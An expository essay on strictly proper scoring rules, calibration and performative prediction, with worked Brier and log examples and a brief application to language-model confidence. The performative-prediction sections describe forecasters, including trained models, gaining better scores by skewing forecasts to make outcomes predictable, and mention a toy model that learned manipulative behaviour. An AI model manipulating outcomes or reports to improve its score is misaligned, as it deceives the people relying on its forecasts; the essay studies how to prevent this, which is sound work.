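# Immodesty of strictly proper scoring rules and what it means for calibrated confidence in language models

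## Credences, scoring rules and calibration

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast based on the probability given to an event and whether the event happened. Meteorologists use scoring rules to check weather forecasts, statisticians and economists use them to pay experts for their opinions, and philosophers use them to measure how good a set of beliefs is. They also serve as training objectives for language models. Some scoring rules are strictly proper, which means that anyone whose probabilities obey the laws of probability expects her own probabilities to score better than any others. Philosophers call this immodesty. It is separate from calibration, which is whether events happen as often as her probabilities imply.

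### One forecast under three rules

Suppose a forecaster is 80% confident of rain tomorrow and reports 80%. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened (80% if it rains, 20% if it stays dry). The absolute-value score is the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome. All three are losses, so lower is better.

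| Rule | Loss if it rains | Loss if it stays dry | Expected loss from reporting 80% | Expected loss from reporting 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Log | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.50 | infinite |
| Absolute value | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.20 |

The last two columns show her expected losses, which she can calculate before she knows the weather. She weights the loss on a wet day by 0.8 and the loss on a dry day by 0.2, her own degrees of confidence in each. Under the Brier score, she expects a loss of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16 if she reports her honest 80%, and 0.20 if she claims certainty. Under the log score, claiming certainty carries a one-in-five risk of an infinite loss. Under the absolute-value score, however, she expects to lose 0.32 by reporting 80% and only 0.20 by reporting 100%, so she has a reason to exaggerate.

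Besides encouraging exaggeration, the absolute-value score can give a lower loss to someone who rules out every possible outcome than to someone who divides their confidence evenly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* gives a case with three propositions of which exactly one is true, like the three possible winners of a race. Someone who gives each horse 1/3 has a total loss of 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3, whichever horse wins. Someone who gives every horse 0, and so is sure that each will lose, has a total loss of only 1. The score may still look like the most natural of the three scoring rules, and it has had serious defenders. Joyce's *Accuracy and Coherence* names Patrick Maher and Paul Horwich among them.

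### The basic terms

The forecaster's 80% is a credence, a degree of confidence in a proposition on a scale from 0 to 1. Credences are coherent if they obey the laws of probability: logical truths get 1, contradictions get 0, and the credence that either of two incompatible propositions is true equals the sum of the credences in each. Credences of 0.8 in rain and 0.4 in no rain are incoherent because they should add up to 1.

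Write s(q, 1) for the loss on a report of q when the event happens, and s(q, 0) for the loss when it does not. A forecaster with credence p who reports q then has, by her own credences, an expected score of

p · s(q, 1) + (1 − p) · s(q, 0).

An observer with a long record of similar days could calculate a different average by replacing p with the share of those days on which it rained. The two averages generally differ, so "expected score" is ambiguous unless we specify whether it is calculated from the forecaster's own credences or from the actual frequencies.

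A scoring rule is proper if no coherent forecaster expects, by her own credences, another report to score better than her own credence. It is strictly proper if she expects every other report to score worse. For a single proposition, strict propriety is the requirement that

p · s(p, 1) + (1 − p) · s(p, 0) < p · s(q, 1) + (1 − p) · s(q, 0)

for every credence p and every other report q. The Brier and log scores satisfy it (the next section has the proof for the Brier score), and the absolute-value score does not. Some rules are proper without being strictly so. Take a rule that charges 1 for leaning the wrong way, nothing for leaning the right way, and a half for a report of exactly 50%. The 80% forecaster expects a loss of 0.2 from the truth, and the same 0.2 from a report of 51% or 99%. She gains nothing by misreporting, but she loses nothing either.

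Immodesty restates this inequality as a property of credences. Credences are immodest under a rule if someone who holds them expects no others to score better, and strictly immodest if she also expects no others to tie. A strictly proper rule is therefore one under which all coherent credences are strictly immodest. Usage varies, and Joyce reserves "immodest" for the strict case.

A scoring rule is truth-directed if it always gives a better score to a credence closer to the truth, as all three rules in the table do. A rule is additive if the total score for a set of credences is the sum of the scores for the individual propositions, as in the horse race.

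The sign of a score is a matter of convention. Hendrickson and Buehler (1971), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters*, give the forecaster a reward, so under a proper score, reporting one's actual credence maximizes the expected score rather than minimizing it as in the table above. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) likewise puts a minus sign in front of the squared distance and treats the result as a utility. Below, a score is a loss unless the word "reward" appears.

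### From weather verification to epistemic value

Brier (1950) introduced the Brier score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. He complained that existing verification schemes tempted weather forecasters to "hedge", that is, to forecast something other than what they thought would occur in order to get a better mark, and he thought he could prevent this when forecasts were stated as probabilities. His formula sums the squared differences between forecast and outcome over all the classes of outcome, here both "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the one-proposition version in the table.

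Brier tested his scoring rule, under which lower scores are better, on ten actual forecasts. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and the forecasts scored 0.19. A forecaster who couldn't tell one occasion from another and said 30% every time would have scored 0.42, and one who always used a climatological figure of 20% would have scored 0.44.

Payment is central to the work of the statistician Leonard Savage, whose paper on eliciting personal probabilities appeared in December 1971, a month after his death. Sono (2006), in *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*, reprints and discusses long passages from that paper's closing section on practice. In that section, Savage names Brier's article as the earliest known reference to proper scoring rules and considers what happens when someone uses such a rule to elicit opinions from a doctor, a lawyer or a geologist.

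Savage saw two obstacles to using scoring rules with experts. Large stakes make an expert think hard, but the value of money to her is not proportional to the amount, so if she has a lot to lose she may shade her report towards 50% to narrow the gap between the two possible payments. He hoped that small or symbolic payments would avoid this distortion. The second obstacle, which seemed to him insurmountable in many cases, is that some forecasts can never be scored. If a geologist's low estimate persuades a company not to drill, nobody learns whether there was oil. Savage also recommended the rules for private use, as practice for people who find their own credences vague.

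In the same year, the philosopher David Lewis approached the inequality from another direction in *Immodest Inductive Methods*. An inductive method is a systematic way of setting credences from evidence. Since credences yield estimates of all sorts of quantities, a method also yields estimates of how accurate various methods are, including itself. Lewis called a method immodest if, by its own estimates, it is at least as accurate as any rival. He thought a good method must be immodest, just as a reader could not go on trusting *Consumer Bulletin* completely if it advised her to buy *Consumer Reports* instead. But he thought immodesty was far from sufficient. A crystal-gazer who looks into her ball to find out whether crystal-gazing is reliable, and sees a "Yes", has an immodest method, but that gives no one a reason to trust it.

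Lewis then applied the test to a family of methods due to Rudolf Carnap. Each method combines the observed sample with an imaginary sample of λ objects, spread evenly over the possible kinds, and uses the frequencies in the combined sample as its credences. The larger λ is, the more slowly the method learns. Lewis used a measure of accuracy based on mean squared error and proved that exactly one value of λ is immodest on any given evidence. If all the objects observed so far are of one kind, that value is 0, so someone who has seen only a single black raven would have to be certain that the next raven is black too.

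Spielman's *Lewis on Immodest Inductive Models* treats the theorem as a proposed solution to the main open problem of Carnap's programme, which was how to choose a method. Lewis was less pleased with the theorem. He kept the demand for immodesty and preferred to give up the measure of accuracy. That measure averaged a method's errors over all samples of a given size, including samples the thinker already knew she did not have, instead of scoring the credences she holds on her actual evidence. Lewis's later note *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty* tightens the definition, so that a method is immodest only if it is more accurate than every rival by its own estimates.

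Philosophers after Lewis used scoring rules to measure epistemic utility, which is the value of holding certain credences in a given state of the world, apart from any practical benefit. Accuracy is the least controversial part of that value, and some philosophers think it is the only part. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, arguments based on epistemic utility now most commonly assume strictly proper rules.

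### Two readings of one inequality

*Generalized Immodesty Principles in Epistemic Utility Theory* (Pérez Carballo, 2023) describes two uses of strictly proper scoring rules. Used to set a forecaster's payment, such a rule rewards honesty, because she cannot expect to earn more by reporting anything other than her true credences. The rule can also measure the epistemic value of credences, in which case a rational thinker is content with her own because she never expects any others to have more value.

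The algebra is the same in both cases, but the letters stand for different things. In the payment case, p is what the forecaster thinks and q is what she writes down, and she can choose q without changing p. In the other case there is no report, and q stands for credences she might have held. Joyce insists that people do not choose their credences to lower a score. "Believing is not an action," he writes, and the score is a tool a third party can use to assess opinions.

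The absolute-value score creates different problems when it sets a forecaster's pay and when it measures the value of beliefs. An employer who docks pay by this score should expect a forecaster who is 80% confident of rain to report 100%. That report is dishonest, and the remedy is a better contract. If the score measures the value of beliefs, a thinker who is 80% confident of rain has misreported nothing, but her own credence implies that she would have a better expected score if she were certain. Either the 80% credence or the measure must be at fault, and most philosophers in this debate blame the measure.

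The two readings also rest on different assumptions. The payment reading assumes that the forecaster has a definite credence before she reports, that she cares only about the score, and that a loss twice as large is twice as bad for her. The last of these assumptions worried Savage. The value reading doesn't involve money, but it needs a reason to think that the formula measures something worth having. Pérez Carballo also points out in a note that the immodesty of rational thinkers implies only that a thinker's present credences come out best by her present values. Concluding that a single rule must make all coherent credences immodest requires an extra premise, for instance that epistemic values alone should never rule out a coherent set of credences as irrational.

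### Calibration

Calibration, unlike anything discussed so far, depends on how often it actually rains. Stated probabilities are calibrated when they match frequencies, so that about 70% of the events given a probability of 70% occur. The idea goes back at least to Frank Ramsey in 1926. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he considers a man who is always going to think the same way about yellow toadstools. Ramsey argued that the best degree of belief for this man to have that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome is, in general, the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome.

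The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, sort the forecasts into groups of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual frequency in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its share of the forecasts:

ECE = Σ (group size / total) × |average confidence − actual frequency|.

Suppose the forecaster makes ten forecasts. On five days she says 80%, and it rains on three of them. On the other five she says 10%, and it rains on one. The gap between forecast and frequency is |0.8 − 0.6| = 0.2 in the first group and |0.1 − 0.2| = 0.1 in the second, so her ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15. On the 80% days, her expected Brier score by her own credences was 0.16, but her actual average was 0.28.

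The ECE depends on how the forecasts are grouped. With all ten in one group, her average confidence is 45% and the frequency of rain is 40%. The ECE then drops to 0.05 because her errors in the two original groups partly cancel. The ECE can also be misleading when the sample is small. Even if rain really had an 80% chance on each of those five days, independently of the others, three or fewer would be wet about a quarter of the time.

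Forecasts can also have a low ECE and be uninformative. A rival who said 40% on all ten days would have an ECE of zero, yet his Brier score would be 0.24 against her 0.225, because his forecasts don't distinguish wet days from dry ones. Brier made a similar point in 1950. After comparing stated with observed frequencies in 85 rain forecasts, he concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale, and warned that a good match alone does not show how useful forecasts are. Savage, in the passages that Sono reprints, describes the extreme case of bad calibration with good information. An expert who always gave a tiny probability to what actually occurs, and to nothing else, would be as useful as an omniscient one to a client who knew his habit.

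For a language model, the event in question is usually that its answer is correct. A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next word or word-piece of a text. Developers first adjust its parameters to lower the log score on a very large body of writing, then train it further on sample answers and with rewards. Researchers can measure its confidence from the probabilities it assigns to the words of an answer, or from verbalized confidence, a figure such as "80%" that the model writes as part of the answer. The simplest reward in use, the correctness reward, is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the written figure does not affect it.

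## How a strictly proper rule makes a forecaster prefer her own credences

A forecaster who is 80% confident of rain expects a smaller Brier loss from reporting 80% than from reporting 100%. A little algebra shows that, whatever her credence, she expects a smaller loss from reporting it than from reporting any other number.

### The Brier and log scores

Under the Brier score, a report of q costs (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it does not. By her own credences, a forecaster with credence p therefore expects a loss of

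p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

The term p(1 − p) is the loss she expects because she is unsure about the event. It does not contain q, so she cannot reduce it by changing her report. The term (p − q)² is zero if she reports p and positive otherwise, so a misreport raises her expected loss by the square of its distance from her credence. If her credence is 80%, reporting 100% adds 0.04 to her expected loss, while reporting 79% adds only 0.0001, so she has very little reason to avoid small misreports.

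For the log score, subtract the expected loss of an honest report from the expected loss of reporting q. The difference is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p and q. To see that it is never negative, take the slope of the expected loss as q varies, which is (q − p)/(q(1 − q)). The slope is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the expected loss falls until q reaches p and then rises.

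The two scores penalize the same misreport very differently. For a forecaster whose credence is 80%, the extra expected losses are:

| Report | Extra Brier loss | Extra log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.010 | 0.026 |
| 90% | 0.010 | 0.044 |
| 99% | 0.036 | 0.429 |
| 100% | 0.040 | infinite |

The Brier score penalizes a forecaster equally for overstating or understating her confidence by ten points, but the log score penalizes her more for overstating it.

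### A recipe for strictly proper rules

Savage found a formula that covers both scores and all the others. Let g(p) be the loss that a forecaster with credence p expects from an honest report. For the Brier score g(p) = p(1 − p), an arch that rises from 0 at p = 0 to 0.25 at p = 0.5 and comes back down to 0 at p = 1. For the log score, g(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is the entropy of the forecast and also has the shape of an arch. Savage's formula recovers the scoring rule from the arch:

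s(q, 1) = g(q) + (1 − q) g′(q)
s(q, 0) = g(q) − q g′(q),

where g′(q) is the slope of the arch at q. Weighting these two losses by p and 1 − p gives an expected loss of g(q) + (p − q) g′(q). Geometrically, this is the height, above the point p, of the straight line that touches the arch at q. If g is strictly concave, meaning that it bends downwards everywhere, each such line lies above the arch except at the point where it touches. The forecaster cannot get below the arch at p, and she reaches it only by reporting q = p.

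The argument also runs backwards. Hold the report q fixed, and the expected loss is a straight line in p. Under a proper rule, g(p) is the height of the lowest of these lines at p, and the lower edge of a collection of straight lines is always concave. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, prove a rigorous version for any finite number of outcomes. They allow an infinite loss only where the forecaster gave zero probability to what happened. With that restriction, a rule is strictly proper if and only if it comes from a strictly concave function in this way. (Their scores are rewards, so their function is convex.)

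Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, approached the same rules through the slopes of the two losses. For smooth rules, as Joyce presents the result, strict propriety requires a positive function w such that

−s′(q, 1)/(1 − q) = s′(q, 0)/q = w(q).

Raising the report slightly from q lowers the forecaster's penalty by (1 − q)w(q) per unit of change if the event happens, and raises it by q·w(q) if it does not. Given her credence p, the expected change in penalty is w(q)(q − p) per unit, so she expects to do better by moving her report towards p from either side. For the Brier score, w(q) is always 2, and for the log score it is 1/(q(1 − q)).

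These equations make it easy to invent new rules. Choose any smooth loss for the case where the event happens, so long as it falls as the report rises, and the equations determine the other loss up to a constant. Joyce gives the example s(q, 1) = (1 − q)³. Its slope is −3(1 − q)², so w(q) = 3(1 − q), and adding up q·w(q) from 0 gives

s(q, 0) = (3q² − 2q³)/2.

A forecaster with credence 80% expects to lose 0.096 under this rule if she reports 80%, 0.098 if she reports 90%, and 0.100 if she reports either 70% or 100%. Someone who is certain that the event will happen loses 0.5 if it does not, but someone who is certain that it will not happen loses 1 if it does. A strictly proper rule therefore does not have to penalize the two kinds of error equally.

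### A proper score as an average over decisions

Schervish's theorem shows that the function w also has a practical meaning. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, explains it with the example of Alice, who is deciding whether to take an umbrella. If she takes it, she loses 1 on a wet day and 2 on a dry one. If she leaves it, she loses 4 on a wet day and nothing on a dry one. To minimize her expected loss, she should take the umbrella if her credence in rain is above 2/5.

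Alice loses at least 1 on a wet day whatever she does. Her credence affects only the extra loss from making the wrong choice, which is 3 if she gets wet without an umbrella and 2 if she carries one on a dry day. Dividing these by their total of 5 gives 3/5 and 2/5. Credences of 30% and 10% lead her to the same choice, and so to the same loss.

Any yes-or-no decision of this kind has a threshold t. Someone whose credence is at or below t does not act, and loses 1 − t if the event happens. Someone whose credence is above t acts, and loses t if it does not happen. Now suppose that Alice does not yet know which decision she will face. She can weight each threshold by how likely it is to come up and by how much would be at stake. Her expected loss from relying on a credence of q is then

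s(q, 1) = ∫ from q to 1 of (1 − t)w(t) dt, if the event happens
s(q, 0) = ∫ from 0 to q of t·w(t) dt, if it does not.

The slopes of these two losses satisfy Schervish's equations, so a proper score is a weighted average of the losses from decisions with different thresholds.

The Brier score gives every threshold equal weight. Levinstein illustrates this with a bet that pays $2 if an event happens, offered at a price drawn at random between $0 and $2. Someone with credence q buys the bet if it costs less than 2q dollars. Averaged over all prices, she misses (1 − q)² dollars of profit by refusing bets she should have taken if the event happens, and loses q² dollars on the bets she bought if it doesn't. The log score puts most of its weight on thresholds near 0 and 1, while the spherical score, another common rule, puts most of its weight near 50%.

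Levinstein doubts that any of these standard weightings fits a real person exactly. When he estimates the chance that his house will burn down next year, the difference between 1% and 0.01% matters a great deal for what insurance he should buy, so his weighting resembles the log score's in that range. But it differs at much smaller probabilities, because the difference between one in a million and one in ten million doesn't affect anything he will do.

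*Gaps in the weights.* In Gneiting and Raftery's version of the theorem, a proper rule is strictly proper if and only if every interval of thresholds, however short, has positive weight. For example, if we remove all the Brier score's weight between 60% and 90%, a forecaster who reports any probability in that range loses 0.01 if it rains and 0.36 if it does not. If her credence is 80%, she expects to lose 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.08 whether she reports 60%, 80% or 90%, because these reports lead to different decisions only at thresholds that have no weight. Reports outside the gap still raise her expected loss, to 0.13 at 50% and about 0.093 at 95%. The rule that penalizes only reports on the wrong side of 50% is the extreme case, with all its weight on that single threshold.

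The choice of weights has practical consequences in medicine. Clinical researchers use decision curve analysis to measure how useful a forecast is at each threshold for acting, and some have criticized the Brier score for failing to reflect clinical usefulness. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) shows how to rescale the decision curve so that its weighted average equals the Brier score or the log score. On this account, the disagreement is largely about how to weight the thresholds. A score that weights a 90% threshold as heavily as a 10% one is of little use to doctors who would never wait for a 90% risk before treating. But giving such high thresholds no weight removes the forecaster's incentive to distinguish between high risks.

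The threshold reading gives a practical reason to use strictly proper scores, and Allan Gibbard also builds on this reason in his account of why accuracy matters. Levinstein concludes that a person who thinks she could face any threshold will evaluate her credences with a strictly proper rule. Someone who knows she will face only a few kinds of decision has no practical need for one.

### Why the exponent has to be 2

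Joyce considers a family of losses of the form |outcome − credence|^z, where z is a positive number. The Brier score is the case z = 2 and the absolute-value score is the case z = 1. All the members are truth-directed, and it may seem arbitrary to prefer one exponent to another. But a forecaster with credence p expects a loss of p(1 − q)^z + (1 − p)q^z, and when z is greater than 1 this is lowest where

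q/(1 − q) = (p/(1 − p))^(1/(z − 1)).

The odds of her best report equal the odds of her credence raised to the power 1/(z − 1). A credence of 80% has odds of 4 to 1. For z = 3 the power is 1/2, so the best odds to report are 2 to 1. For z = 1.5 the power is 2, so the best odds are 16 to 1.

| Exponent z | Best report with credence 0.8 | Expected loss from reporting 0.8 | Expected loss from the best report |
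|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.109 | 0.089 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.215 | 0.194 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.320 | 0.200 |

An exponent above 2 penalises large errors so heavily that the forecaster's best report is closer to 50% than her credence. With an exponent between 1 and 2, her best report is more extreme than her credence. Even z = 2.01 moves the best report for a credence of 0.8, though only to about 0.798. With any exponent above 1 other than 2, the only immodest credences are 0, 1/2 and 1.

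At z = 1 the formula for the odds no longer applies. The expected loss for a credence of 80% is 0.8 − 0.6q, which falls in a straight line to its minimum at q = 1. Exponents below 1 also favour certainty, so any exponent of 1 or less has the same problem as in the horse race. In Joyce's version, someone who believes that a die is fair expects to do worse than someone who is certain, of each face, that it will not come up.

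A rule is improper because of how its two losses are paired, not because of the shape of either one. If the loss is (1 − q)³ when the event happens, the rule is improper when the loss for an event that does not happen is q³, but strictly proper when that loss is (3q² − 2q³)/2. Even the absolute-value score's loss of 1 − q for an event that happens gives a strictly proper rule when paired with a loss of −q − ln(1 − q) for an event that does not.

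### What the proof takes for granted

These derivations depend on the assumptions that the forecaster's credences are coherent, that she can report any number from 0 to 1, that a loss twice as large is twice as bad for her, and that her report does not affect the event.

Norton (2017), in *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities*, considers someone with incoherent credences of 0.8 in rain and 0.4 in no rain. If she uses these numbers to weight her possible losses under the Brier score, her best reports are 2/3 and 1/3, which are her credences divided by their sum. Norton objects that the score rewards her for lying, since she does best by pretending that her credences are probabilities. He takes this as a sign that the Brier score favours probabilities from the start. But he finds such rules harmless for the narrower purpose of eliciting credences that are already coherent.

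If a form accepts only multiples of ten per cent, a forecaster with a credence of 96% cannot report it. Under the Brier score, her best available report is 100%, because it is closer to her credence than 90% is. Under the log score, her best available report is 90%, because 100% carries a 4% risk of an infinite loss. Strict propriety guarantees that her true credence has the best expected score by her own lights, but strictly proper rules can rank the other reports differently.

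The assumption about value matters because if her disvalue for a loss is not proportional to its size, she in effect faces a different rule. Suppose she minds the square root of her Brier loss. The square root of (1 − q)² is 1 − q, so she in effect faces the absolute-value score, and with a credence of 80% she does best to report 100%. If large losses matter disproportionately to her, so that she minds her Brier loss raised to the power 1.5, she in effect faces the rule with exponent z = 3 and does best to report 67%, which is the shading towards 50% that worried Savage.

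An employer can cause a similar distortion by adjusting the scores. Meteorologists often use a skill score, which compares a forecaster's loss with that of a standard forecast, such as the usual frequency of rain for the season. Gneiting and Raftery note that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and the employer divides the forecaster's Brier loss for one day by the loss from a forecast of 30%. The divisor is 0.49 on a wet day and 0.09 on a dry one, so errors on dry days count for much more. A forecaster with a credence of 80% would then minimize her expected loss by reporting about 42%. For the Brier score, the advantage of misreporting shrinks when the employer compares totals over many forecasts.

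### Forecasts that change the event

The remaining assumption fails whenever people act on a forecast in ways that change the outcome. It also fails when a language model chooses the answer it then rates. John McCarthy stated the assumption in 1956, in one of the earliest papers on scoring rules, and most later work has kept it.

Consider a newspaper that publishes the probability q that a certain bank will suffer a run. A higher figure frightens more depositors. Suppose the probability of a run, once the newspaper has published q, is 0.24 + 0.4q, and the forecaster knows this. The only accurate forecast is 40%, since 0.24 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.4. But her expected Brier loss, by the credence she would have after publishing, is

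0.24 − 0.08q + 0.2q²,

which is lowest at q = 0.2. If she publishes 20%, the probability of a run is 32% and she expects to lose 0.232. If she publishes the accurate 40%, she expects to lose 0.240.

The earlier decomposition explains why the inaccurate forecast has the better expected score. When the forecast had no influence on the event, the forecaster could not change the term p(1 − p). Now her report changes p. Publishing 20% adds 0.0144 to her expected penalty because it is 12 points off, but it also makes the event more predictable, which reduces p(1 − p) by 0.0224.

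Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study this problem in general in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. They call a forecast a fixed point if it equals the forecaster's credence once she has made it, as 40% does here. They prove that for every strictly proper rule, there are situations with exactly one fixed point in which some other forecast has a better expected score. They also show that if the way the event depends on the forecast is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, then with probability 1 no forecast strictly between the extremes is both accurate and optimal.

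They also limit how far the best report can be from the truth. With two outcomes and the Brier score, the gap is at most the strength of the forecast's influence times the report's distance from 50%. In the bank example, this limit is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, which equals the error found above. In simulations with five outcomes and randomly generated influences, the average distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities was 0.10.

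Replacing the Brier score with a different strictly proper rule only partly reduces the error. If there are two outcomes and a known limit on the forecast's influence, Oesterheld and colleagues can design a rule that makes the error as small as they like. But the stakes under any such rule vary enormously from one probability to another. In their example, an expert would have millions of dollars at stake near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can reduce the error below a certain size, which for weak influences grows at least in proportion to the influence.

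Accuracy is not the only concern, because several forecasts may be accurate. In a more complicated version of the bank example, Oesterheld and colleagues have readers react so that 10%, 60% and 90% are all fixed points. The expected Brier losses from these honest forecasts are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. Since the 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected loss, the score gives the forecaster no reason to prefer the one that leaves the bank probably safe to the one that probably ruins it.

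One way to remove the incentive is to have the forecaster treat the probability of the event as fixed while she chooses her report. In the first bank example, suppose she starts at 20% and sees that the resulting probability is 32%. She then reports 32%, which raises the probability to 36.8%, and if she keeps updating this way, her reports converge to 40%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several such learning procedures lead to fixed points under suitable conditions. If there are several fixed points, which one she reaches depends on where she starts, not on a preference for predictable outcomes.

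Other researchers change the scoring rule or the question. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had already shown in a two-outcome model that strictly proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids this within the model. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, begin with cases where no accurate forecast exists. Suppose a government imposes social distancing exactly when a forecaster gives more than a 50% chance of many Covid cases, and distancing always prevents them. A forecast above 50% then ensures few cases, and any other forecast ensures many. The forecaster can still be right if she makes two conditional forecasts, one of many cases without distancing and one of few cases with it.

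Conditional forecasts, however, create another incentive to mislead, because the forecaster can influence which condition comes about. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) retells an example by Othman and Sandholm in which a decision-maker wants a project to succeed and asks an expert about two plans. The first would succeed with probability 50% and the second with probability 25%. If the expert reports both probabilities honestly, the decision-maker picks the first plan, and the expert's expected log loss is 0.69. If she instead gives the first plan only a 20% chance and reports the second honestly, the decision-maker picks the second, and her expected loss falls to 0.56 because that plan's result is easier to predict.

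Hudson's solution is to ask two or more experts and score each one relative to the others. An expert then gains nothing by making the outcome more predictable, since her rivals benefit as much as she does. The decision-maker judges each plan by the most favourable forecast any expert gives for it. If one expert says 20% for the first plan and the other honestly says 50%, the decision-maker still picks the first plan, and the dishonest expert expects to score 0.22 less than the honest one. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker chooses the best plan and all the experts are honest about it. The proof relies on the strong assumption that all the experts know the true probabilities. In a toy environment, training on this relative score made predictions more accurate and could remove manipulative behaviour that a model had already learned.

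Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules generally fail even when the forecaster makes conditional forecasts, and they offer two remedies. If the forecast serves a decision-maker whose goals are known, the forecaster's payment can combine the decision-maker's utility with a suitably scaled strictly proper score. The other remedy is to score her on an estimate of the divergence between her forecast and the probabilities it brings about. For the Brier score, that divergence is the (p − q)² term alone, so she no longer gains by making the event more predictable, and 40% becomes her best report in the bank example. Estimating the divergence requires two independent outcomes under the same forecast. If each is recorded as 1 or 0, the product (first outcome − q)(second outcome − q) averages to (p − q)². A newspaper that publishes one forecast about one bank sees only one outcome,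 so it can't make this estimate.

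## Arguments that accuracy must be measured by a strictly proper rule

An employer who wants honest forecasts has an obvious reason to pay forecasters by a strictly proper rule. Someone who wants to measure how good credences are, with no payment or report involved, needs a different reason, because credences closer to the truth also score better under the absolute-value rule, which is not strictly proper. Some philosophers look for that reason in what it means to trust one's own credences, and others in what credences are used for.

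### Credences that undermine themselves

Lewis's comparison with *Consumer Bulletin* can be written as an argument about inductive methods.

1. Someone who trusts a method completely accepts all its estimates, including its estimates of how accurate various methods are.
2. If the method's estimates favour a rival, she therefore accepts that the rival is the better bet for accuracy.
3. If she wants accurate credences, she then has a reason to switch to the rival.
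4. So nobody who wants accurate credences can go on completely trusting a method whose own estimates favour a rival.

The argument assumes a measure of accuracy, so when a credence does badly by its own estimates, the argument doesn't show whether the credence or the measure is at fault. It also doesn't cover ties, since a magazine that ranks a competitor level with itself gives its readers no reason to cancel their subscriptions.

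Joyce responds to the first problem by arguing that some credences are so clearly rational that we should reject any accuracy measure that conflicts with them. His argument has two parts, one about self-trust and one about objective chances.

1. A coherent person's expected values are her best estimates. If she expects other credences to score better than her own, then by her own estimate they are better credences to have.
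2. That gives her a reason not to rely on her own credences.
3. An acceptable rule should not put anyone in this position when her credences are clearly the rational ones to hold.
4. For any coherent credences, someone could know that they match the objective chances, and know nothing else that bears on the outcome.
5. Those credences would then clearly be the rational ones for her to hold.
6. So under an acceptable rule, no coherent person expects other credences to score better than her own.

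Joyce compares the person in the second premise to someone who says "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", an example of Moore's paradox. Her reason to give up her credences is only provisional, since she may have non-epistemic reasons to keep them. But Joyce thinks it is enough to make her position epistemically untenable.

The fifth premise relies on another idea of Lewis's, the Principal Principle, which says roughly that someone who knows the chance of an event, and has no further relevant information, should adopt that chance as her credence. Someone who knows that a die is fair should give each face 1/6. If we measure her accuracy by the rule with exponent 3, her total loss over the six faces is 0.60, however the die lands. If she had given each face about 31%, her total loss would have been 0.48. Under this rule, someone who knows exactly what the chances are does best with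 credences that add up to 185%, so Joyce would reject the rule.

Joyce's fourth premise does not require tomorrow's rain to have an objective chance of 80%. A rule that depends only on credences and truth values has to treat every 80% credence alike. If it can't rule out an 80% credence that a coin will land heads when the coin is known to have an 80% chance of doing so, it can't rule out the forecaster's 80% credence in rain either. Some critics have still offered counterexamples to the premise.

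Joyce calls the resulting demand, that a scoring rule should never exclude a coherent set of credences in advance, Minimal Coherence. He finds it hard to deny, since even people who don't think rationality requires coherence should hesitate to forbid it. He admits that some people, including Maher, oppose the requirement of immodesty, so he also considers a weaker one, that no alternative should score better than a coherent set of credences in every possible outcome. The absolute-value score fails this requirement too, as the horse race showed.

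### Is wanting the truth enough?

Joyce adapted part of his argument from Gibbard, but Gibbard argues in *Rational Credence and the Value of Truth* that a love of truth does not lead to strictly proper rules.

1. Someone who wants truth for its own sake wants her credences to be as high as possible in truths and as low as possible in falsehoods.
2. Any truth-directed rule respects that desire.
3. The absolute-value rule is truth-directed, but it is not proper.
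4. So wanting truth for its own sake does not commit her to a proper rule.

Levinstein shares the doubt. He finds propriety hard to justify by reflecting on inaccuracy alone, and points out that it excludes the two most familiar measures of distance, the absolute-value score and Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared errors). For example, someone with credences of 0.9 in rain and 0.1 in no rain expects those credences to be at a Euclidean distance of 0.25 from the truth, but she expects certainty of rain to be at a distance of only 0.14.

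Gibbard thinks strictly proper rules are special because credences guide action. Suppose the forecaster who is 80% confident of rain could make herself certain, to improve her expected absolute-value score. She would then be willing to pay 95 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it rains. By her original credence the bet is worth 80 cents, so she would expect the change to cost her 15 cents. If she would want to replace her credences for the sake of accuracy, she would no longer want to act on them. Joyce uses Gibbard's term "guidance value" for what such credences lack.

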